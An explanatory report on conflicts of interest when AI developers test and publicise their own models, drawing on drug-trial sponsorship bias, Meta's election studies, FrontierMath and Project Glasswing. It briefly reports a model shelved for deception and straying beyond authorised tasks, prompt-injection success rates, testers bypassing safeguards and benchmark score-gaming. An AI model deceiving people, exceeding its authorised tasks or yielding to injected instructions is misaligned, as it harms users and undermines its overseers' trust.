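# Conflicts of Interest in AI Developers' Own Safety and Governance Research

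## When is a developer's own safety research a conflict of interest?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies that train and sell AI models, also do much of the research into how dangerous those models are. Before releasing a model, they test it for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and they publish results in a system card, a document released with the model. Some also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models and the safeguards against them, and safety frameworks, which set out in advance what the company will do if a model has a dangerous ability. Others write policy papers on how governments should regulate the industry. Customers, investors, insurers and regulators use this work but can seldom check it. A developer therefore has a financial interest in the results of research that it designs, pays for and reports.

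Developers' safety research is also influential among scientists. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 383 safety and reliability papers from five large companies between January 2020 and March 2025, and 795 from six American universities. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities.

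### What a conflict of interest is

Medicine has argued about this longest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, start from the US Institute of Medicine's definition, under which a conflict of interest exists where a secondary interest, such as income, might unduly sway a professional's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* stresses that a conflict is only the potential for biased behaviour, so it can exist without anything improper happening. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, observe that lawyers take this for granted and manage their conflicts without shame, while physicians tend to hear the term as a charge against their character. The lawyers' usage is the right one for AI developers. A company that tests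 its own model has a conflict because of its position, and whether that position biased a particular result is a separate empirical question.

A developer's primary interest is less obvious. Companies owe duties to their shareholders, and Wiersma and colleagues recount the philosopher Christopher Mayes's argument that the concept of a conflict of interest fails once nobody agrees whose interest comes first. Mayes's example is an Australian fertility company whose code of conduct told physicians that their primary responsibility was to the company and its shareholders. Bero and Grundy's account suggests that conflicts matter for people who make expert judgements on behalf of others, and that the primary interest is that of whoever relies on the judgement. A developer that tests a model to find bugs, fixes them and makes no claims is just doing business. But when it publishes a finding that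 the model is safe enough, and expects a hospital or a ministry to act on it, accuracy comes first. The same applies when it decides to release a model whose failures would harm strangers.

The most obvious secondary interest is financial, such as revenue from the release or the shares an employee holds. Another is career advancement, since a safety researcher may want a promotion and an outside evaluator may hope for a job at the company whose model they are evaluating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off early, so that a launch can go ahead on time. It calls the developer's position a "structural conflict of interest".

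Scholars disagree about whether ideological interests count as conflicts of interest. A researcher may believe that advanced AI threatens humanity, or that the world will be better off if their own employer builds it first. Bero and Grundy would not count these beliefs as conflicts. They argue that a person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, and that the bias it causes has a predictable direction, neither of which is true of a conviction. They also worry about misuse of the label, citing an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration in which every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry. Wiersma and colleagues disagree, arguing that the wish for status or advancement can motivate people as strongly as money does, and that the two are often hard to separate. This disagreement matters less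 for employees of an AI developer than it does in medicine, because their salary, shares and promotion all depend on one employer and mostly create a bias in the same direction. Beliefs can bias research in any direction, and the industry's critics hold them as much as its staff do.

### Who did the work

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for product testing, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product assesses it. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer or a regulator acting for consumers would. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

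Writers on AI audits use "second-party" inconsistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) applies it to the developer's contractors and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual tie to the developer. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a second party is a contractual counterparty, such as a public body buying software, and a third party can be someone hired to do the audit. An outside laboratory that a developer pays to test a model is therefore a second party under the 2024 definition and a third party under the 2022 one.

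ISO/IEC classifies evaluations by who controls them. A consultant who acts for the developer and under its control is doing first-party work, regardless of whose name is on the report. This test suits AI better than one based on contracts, because almost any close examination of a commercial model requires some agreement with the company. Commissioned work can be first-party evaluation, if the developer directs it, or third-party evaluation, if the organisation doing it neither built the system nor answers to the company that did. Full independence requires more. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, include among its conditions freedom from undue influence by whoever supplies the computing power and other infrastructure for the tests.

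### From a test to a decision

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, includes the sample claim "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. To produce a claim like this, staff choose what to test, run the tests and compare the scores with some threshold. Managers decide which results to release, and somebody drafts the wording. Purchasing offices then use the claim to decide whether to sign a contract, investors use it to price the risk of a scandal, and regulators may read it too.

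These readers mostly take the result as given. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people commonly use a developer's published figures instead of running new tests, partly because reading them takes no computing power. Yet Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. By the time anyone acts on the claim, the choices behind it are no longer visible, and bias can enter at four of them.

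A sponsor can skew a field by influencing which questions it studies, even if no single study is wrong. According to Bero and Grundy, Coca-Cola's sponsorship of public-health research shifted the field towards exercise as the remedy for obesity and away from diet. Strauss and colleagues suspect something similar in AI. Company papers increasingly focus on pre-release work, such as testing and alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend), and only 4% of them deal with high-stakes issues in actual use, such as persuasion, medical settings or business liability. The share for universities was only 6%, though, so most of this neglect must have causes that academics share. More direct evidence of motive comes from a representative of a for-profit developer, who told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics,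 or if regulation forces us".

Testers decide how hard to push a model to show what it can do, how to score a partly correct answer, and where to set the danger threshold. A weak attempt to draw out an ability yields a low score, which makes the model look safe. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists ways a test can mislead. Questions about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a test may be so difficult that it misses risks the model already poses. Outsiders can seldom find such faults from the published record. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of public AI test results, reports that nearly all of them lack the inputs needed to rerun the test, and that the gap is widest when developers report on their own models.

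**The decision to publish.** Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued at release, and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties, for the detail they gave on social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The comparison favors third parties, because their papers were included for covering one of these topics, while developers' reports scored zero on every topic they omitted. Still, one interviewee said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Reporting on safety benchmarks is better, with *Evaluation Cards* putting first-party-only reporting at 0.8%, against 15.1% for benchmarks of agentic ability, meaning a model's skill at carrying out tasks by itself. But those figures cover only published results, so they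 omit any test that a developer ran and shelved.

A company with a product to launch has a strong incentive to turn "we found no evidence that the model can help", which describes a search, into "the model cannot help", which is a claim about the world. The Forum advises outside reviewers to look for this change, and for safety arguments that rely on supportive data while dismissing the rest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) finds that developers vary considerably in how they report chemical and biological tests. It suggests that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, which would make it harder to explain such results away afterwards.

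### Selective reporting in numbers

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which safety results to publish, even when every published figure is true. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one safety test by luck. If the developer runs 20 independent tests, the model has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of passing at least one, and the developer could publish that pass without the failures. With 60 tests, the chance is about 95%.

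Suppose a safe model passes any one test 95% of the time and an unsafe model passes 5% of the time. If the developer fixes a single test in advance, a safe model is 19 times as likely to pass it as an unsafe one (0.95 divided by 0.05). If the developer instead runs 20 independent tests and can report any pass, a safe model is practically certain to pass at least one, while an unsafe model does so 64% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 1.6. The reported pass is then barely evidence of safety, though the sentence in the system card would be the same in both cases. Real tests overlap, so their results tend to be correlated, which lowers the 64%; if all 20 were in effect the same test, the figure would be back at 5%. Readers need to know how many tests were run, because an unsafe model of this kind would pass one in 20 on average.

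Selective reporting has also been documented in tests of capability. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could test several private variants there and choose the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of a more everyday version, in which a study collects eight outcome measures and reports only the two that showed a significant effect.

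### Incentives to overstate danger

So far the bias has been towards reassurance, as it usually would be before a release, because a finding of low risk helps the release go ahead. At other times, a developer can benefit from raising alarm. A model that can find serious flaws in software is both a hazard and a product, so a warning about it is also an advertisement. Alarm can also build support for strict regulation, which can suit a large company. Reuel and colleagues note that heavier reporting requirements could disproportionately burden small developers. One of their interviewees wanted governments to draw on technical experts "not necessarily from companies" to prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

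Researchers have documented silence and selective disclosure, but deliberate exaggeration of danger is still mostly inferred from motive. Even so, the possibility of exaggeration means that an alarming result should not automatically be taken as a sign of candour. Bero and Grundy's requirement that a conflict push in a consistent direction also still holds, because they apply it within a given set of circumstances. The reader therefore has to ask which decision the claim is meant to influence.

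### The case for testing in-house

In-house research is still necessary. The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes" and that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones. According to its report, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work on the most advanced models, and few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with expertise in fields such as biosecurity. Outside studies also take substantial time and money, especially when the assessors must invent new methods. Some tests require versions of a model with fewer safeguards than the public one, which a company will hesitate to share. An internal team already has the model and can test each version during training.

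The Forum represents companies that would have to submit to outside checks, so it has a stake in the case it makes, but much of that case holds up. Reuel and colleagues, who are critical of developers' reporting, accept that only developers can speak with authority about matters such as the origin of training data. However, the argument from access is weaker than it looks, since outsiders know less partly because developers decide what to show them.

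*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes much further and calls self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". One of its non-financial reasons is that internal test teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for the failures that such people can imagine. The conclusion is sound if "ensuring" means guaranteeing, but outside laboratories can't guarantee safety either. Brundage and colleagues argue, more defensibly, that auditing should complement internal work, and they point out that government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers then fixed before release. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend drawing on the industry's expertise and checking its safety claims independently, under the motto "trust but verify".

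Both sides want assessments to combine inside knowledge with outside scrutiny, but they disagree about who should decide when outsiders are brought in. The Forum would have developers engage assessors at whatever times and depths seem most likely to produce meaningful results. Brundage and colleagues object that developers already have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, which leaves the party with the conflict of interest making several of the choices it made when it tested the model itself.

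## Does a funder's interest change what research finds?

A developer's control over a study does not necessarily change the result. To find out whether it tends to, researchers would have to compare many studies funded by interested parties with similar studies that were not. Medical researchers have done this for decades. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trial reports declare their funding and that trials within one field are often similar enough to pool.

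### Drug and device trials

The main synthesis is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues published in 2017 through Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The authors pooled the comparisons as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

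| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

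If 50 of every 100 independently funded trials favour the drug, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do. That is a substantial difference, but a sponsored trial with a good result is still evidence that the drug works.

The review rates its evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Those ratings are more modest than the claim of Lisa Bero, its senior author, who called the review "definitive evidence" of bias (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). Sponsors were also not assigned to trials at random. A company may pay for a large trial only when early results look promising, and its trials would then succeed more often even without bias. The pattern also does not appear in every specialty. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome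 in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found a significant link and six did not. Only two of the 11 used a systematic search for trials, so together they are weak evidence for or against a link.

The findings on study quality matter most for AI. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they generated random sequences, concealed upcoming assignments, followed up patients or reported outcomes. Sponsored trials were more often well blinded, meaning the people involved did not know who was getting which treatment. By the usual checklist, company trials were at least as well run as the others, yet they favoured the company more often. The reviewers concluded that standard assessments of bias cannot explain the difference in results.

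### How a well-run study can mislead

Randomisation and blinding reduce bias in a trial's comparison, but they don't ensure that the trial makes the right comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A drug can beat a placebo in a well-run trial and still be worse than a rival's product. An AI developer that reports its new model as safer than its previous one has chosen its comparator in a similar way.

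The choice of what to measure can also change what a study finds. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) give the example of a Twitter (now X) study of notes that users write to correct misleading posts. The study found a meaningful drop in engagement after a note appeared. But most sharing had already happened by then, and engagement with any post declines with time. If the researchers had measured total sharing, both before and after the note, they would have reached a very different conclusion.

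A sponsor can also influence research by choosing which scientists to fund, without interfering in their studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". In cardiology, drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Those researchers became prominent partly because of the money, and their methods spread as a result. No one had to alter a result or feel any pressure. Conflict-of-interest policies that look for improper behaviour by individuals can miss this kind of influence, because there may be no such behaviour.

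Companies can also choose which results to publish. Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. The bans came during a surge in hate speech around the 2020 protests. That surge later subsided on all platforms, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper on a failed measure against hate speech, though they think the company had probably tried other measures. Their article argues for a position and uses examples chosen to support it, but outsiders cannot test their suspicion of selective publication without the company's records.

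### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began a joint project with academics on how its platforms affected that year's US election, and tried to give these outsiders real control. Seventeen academics took part on the condition that they could publish whatever they found without interference, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and universities, had recommended the academic team's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the outsiders had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

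The project also had an appointed observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission" (discussed in Hendrix 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

The academics took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the research. They controlled the design, the interpretation and the framing of the papers. But Meta kept the raw data, could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let them invent and test new versions of the feed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the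 journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platform, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed, with good reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and top journals like them. Four papers appeared in July 2023, and many headlines presented them as evidence that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. Of about 17 planned papers, Tech Policy Press lists only two more published by the end of 2024.

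Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner, some of the researchers and officials at *Science* objected that Meta was overstating or mischaracterising the findings. This resembles the gap between results and conclusions in sponsored drug trials, except that here it was between the papers and the company's publicity. The academics had insisted on their own press team and persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers.

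A more serious problem emerged in 2024: the algorithm in one of the experiments had been changed. The experiment, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It compared Facebook users given a reverse chronological feed with users who kept the normal algorithmic feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, but the type of feed had little effect on political attitudes. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, that there was "limited evidence" of any influence on attitudes and behaviour off the platform.

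But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had altered the normal feed around the election, introducing 63 emergency changes to make untrustworthy news less visible. The paper they were criticizing did not report these changes. Using a different Meta dataset, they estimated that the changes had cut the untrustworthy share of news views by about 24%.

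By a rough calculation, the algorithmic feed's advantage under ordinary conditions would have been about 22% instead of 40.9% (1 − 0.591/0.76) if the changes had applied during the whole experiment and the two studies had measured the same thing. But the changes covered only a little over half of the experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have distorted their estimate. The correction is therefore uncertain, but may well be large.

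The original authors replied that their results were relative to the algorithm in use at the time, that their paper had warned of this, and that their overall conclusions stood. They accepted that readers should not extend the results to other periods. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* adds that Meta had no right to approve the paper before publication, although 12 of its staff were co-authors. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' description of the changes as "secret" is therefore too strong.

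Nothing here shows that Meta altered the feed to improve the result. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but that did not help, because Meta could change the feed they were studying. AI developers can likewise change a model while an outsider is testing it through their servers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to the project's statistics. In one study, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015, which would normally count as significant. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. In an earlier in-house study, Meta's researchers had accepted any p-value under 0.1 as evidence that the company's products improved well-being. The comparison shows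 that a company's research can require less evidence for benefits than for harms. It is hardly proof of manipulation, because the correction was good practice and the outside academics had the final say on methods.

### Industry ties in social media research

The Meta project was unusually open about who paid. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked how common such openness is in the field. They examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A link meant funding, employment or joint work with a company's staff within the three to five years that the journal's disclosure policy covers.

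At least one author had a tie to industry on 49% of the articles, but only 20% revealed any such link in the affiliations, acknowledgements or a formal statement. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the authors could have disclosed. Only 21% of authors had a tie, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

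Editors and reviewers had industry ties too. Among articles with an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent link to industry, and none of the articles disclosed it. About 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names were public also had a recent link. The paper's estimate, extrapolated from those reviewers, is that about 80% of the articles involved someone with industry ties at some stage from writing to acceptance. This figure is the least certain because reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical. The other estimates are probably too low, since public records captured only 14% of the years of company funding that editors listed on their CVs.

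An industry tie does not by itself show bias, and the study did not test whether articles with ties reached conclusions more favourable to industry. It did find that ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. That pattern would suit companies that prefer to focus on their users' behaviour. The authors cannot say whether funding changed researchers' interests or went to researchers who already had those interests. They also declare their own industry ties, including a Meta grant on which one of them was senior personnel and Microsoft funding for a research centre to which two belong.

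### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of undisclosed funding in AI testing involves FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Fortune (2025) reported that leading models scored under 2% until December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%.

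On the day of that announcement, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. A post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that people who had worked on the benchmark had not known of OpenAI's involvement. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. To prevent leaks, Epoch had told them not to put their problems in emails or shared online editors, but many did not know that OpenAI could see the problems.

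Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

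Epoch's accounts of what it was allowed to disclose differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, first wrote on LessWrong that the contract had "specifically prevented" it from disclosing the source of the money. In a later, more exact statement, Epoch said it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some but not others. Besiroglu apologised and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal.

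The held-out set was also a weaker safeguard than it first seemed. Besiroglu replied that it already allowed independent checks. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for the 25% score until it had run its own test, though he personally believed the score was legitimate.

OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters on LessWrong noted that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring successive versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. This would be hard to detect from outside, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did it.

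*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch published its own results in April 2025 and that o3 did worse than OpenAI had stated. According to BusinessGhana, the score was around 10%. Epoch suggested innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290). OpenAI's December figures had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. The FrontierMath case therefore shows a failure of disclosure, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's 25% figure was false. The failure harmed contributors, who could not choose whether to work for OpenAI, and readers, who believed the benchmark was closed to every developer.

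Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to make that information public. It now discloses on its benchmark page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also lists a June 2026 correction of errors in 42% of the problems, which is a reason to treat both o3 scores with caution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page gives different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. Companies can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch commits to offering access uniformly and giving no one exclusive rights.

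### In-house findings that hurt the company

Companies' own researchers do find bad news, and sometimes the company acts on it against its commercial interest. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Commercial interest therefore does not always determine the result of in-house testing.

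The episode is evidence against the idea that in-house safety work is only for show. It is weaker evidence about how often such work is biased, because outsiders hear of an unfavourable test result mainly when the company acts on it or publishes it, or when it leaks. They don't know how many models passed narrowly or after a change to the test. The decision was also not purely a sacrifice, because avoiding a release that might go badly wrong can be in a company's long-term interest.

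The history of older industries suggests that companies often find harms more easily than they disclose them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers, and that Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming from the late 1970s. Both industries kept the findings to themselves. Meta's researchers found that posts close to the theme of eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Four Meta employees have alleged to the US Congress that the company hid research on risks to children and deleted evidence. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. In all these cases the researchers had reached unwelcome conclusions, so any bias came afterwards, in what the company chose to release.

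### From medicine to AI

Many writers apply the history of drug and tobacco research to AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), for example, uses it to question the funding of outside evaluators. The mechanisms carry over because an AI developer also chooses the comparison, the measure and the wording. A reader who checks only whether a test was well run will miss all three choices.

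The medical numbers apply less well to AI. The ratio of 1.27 is about whether a drug works, which corresponds to a claim about an AI model's capability, such as a mathematics score. A safety claim is closer to a drug trial's findings on harms, where the medical evidence is thinnest. Cochrane could pool only four papers on harms, and its interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so the result is compatible with a large bias, no bias, or a bias in the opposite direction. Medicine also has thousands of comparable trials and declared funding, while AI has a handful of leading developers whose tests differ from one model to the next.

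The direction of the bias is also harder to predict in AI research. A drug company almost always wants its drug to look effective and safe, but an AI developer can gain from alarm as well as from reassurance. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) accepts much of the tobacco comparison but notes that some leading figures in AI publicise the risks of their own technology, which cigarette makers did not do. A pooled average of AI studies could therefore hide biases in both directions.

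Controlled studies of AI evaluators are scarce, so most direct evidence comes from individual cases such as FrontierMath. The closest experiment studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an equivalent for AI, researchers would give the same model to several evaluators, randomize which of them the developer selects and pays, and compare their reports. This would require a willing developer and, for the most dangerous capabilities, more qualified evaluators than now exist.

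## How do developers use their own safety research with customers, partners and investors?

Safety research helps developers sell their products. A bank or hospital that wants to use an AI model has to satisfy its own lawyers and security staff, and the developer's test results are often the most detailed evidence available. Developers also use these results to attract partners, reach agreements with governments and raise money. Using the results this way is proper, since a buyer should want to know how a product did in testing, but it becomes a problem when developers claim more than their tests support.

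### Sales to businesses

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it told customers that the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model. Prompt injection is an attempt to hijack a model through the documents and web pages it reads, and it worries companies that want to give a model access to their email. The evidence came from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built and ran, and the model did beat its rivals on it. But the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a single attempt still worked about one time in 20, and that an attacker who tried ten different attacks would succeed about a third of the time.

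Anthropic had published those figures itself, and its claim was true as a comparison. But a bank deciding whether to let the model read customers' messages needs the absolute rate, and would have to read beyond the headline claim to find it.

Developers also show customers certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run an AI management system, which includes policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An accredited audit firm inspects the system and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. Microsoft has one for its 365 Copilot assistant, and Google Cloud has one for a range of AI services. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025 as a certification "for responsible AI".

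That phrase could mislead a buyer. The auditors examine how the company manages risk, but they do not test whether a model gives dangerous advice, and the standard lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO's rules for certification bodies forbid clients to use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has passed. A certificate still has some value because an outsider has checked that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, which is more than a system card offers. But the company pays the auditor and chooses which products to include, so a purchasing office should at least read the statement of scope.

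### Memoranda with governments

In 2025, the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February), OpenAI (July) and Google DeepMind (December). The agreements are not legally binding, and they cover both safety and business. OpenAI's, for example, covers technical cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, as well as the use of AI in public services and investment in data centres. Anthropic promised to keep working with AISI and to explore how Claude could help government agencies. In January 2026, the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its GOV.UK website, and the company presented the project as a continuation of the memorandum.

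A developer benefits from such a memorandum because it can tell other customers that a government works with it on safety, although signing does not mean that the government has found the developer's models safe. The arrangement also gives the government a conflict of interest, because AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed the memoranda and wants the companies to invest in Britain.

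There is no sign that this has softened AISI's findings. In December 2025, it reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined. A department courting investors would not choose to publish that, so AISI's record is better evidence of its independence than anything in the memoranda.

### OpenAI's economic research

Some research helps a company's policy position more than its sales. OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects work, and their findings could encourage or discourage regulation, depending on how alarming they are. In December 2025, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* that the company had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. WIRED relied on four unnamed people, who said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from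 the team, including that of the economist Tom Cunningham. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it puts AI into the world, so it should build solutions as well as publish on problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the economists do rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause, and that the scope of their work had grown since the company hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

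OpenAI's publications don't show whether pressure from managers changed what its researchers study. In 2023, its researchers helped to write a paper estimating that AI language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. A large study in September 2025, which Chatterji helped to write, instead described what people use ChatGPT for and how they benefit. The change of subject could reflect pressure from managers, or just that by 2025 the company had hundreds of millions of users to study. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need a list of the projects that staff proposed and managers turned down.

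However, the economists' place in the company gives some reason to doubt that their research was separate from its political work. According to WIRED, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political and public affairs.

Anthropic has the same conflict in the other direction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and the company publishes an index of how AI is changing work. Evidence that AI is disrupting jobs supports both Amodei's policy position and the impression that Claude can replace staff.

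### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the closest link between a safety finding and a commercial programme. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. *AI, at a Crossroads* recounts that these included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release publicly. Through the project, Anthropic instead offered access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

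The 11 launch partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay five times the price of its best public model at the time. Four other launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, so they had a financial interest in the model they praised.

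Some observers thought the announcement was overhyped. The figure of "thousands" rested partly on extrapolation. Security professionals working for Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Under ISO/IEC's test of who controls an assessment, this is still first-party evaluation. Anthropic withheld most of the details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. It published digital fingerprints of some of the unpublished reports so that it could later prove it had written them by that date.

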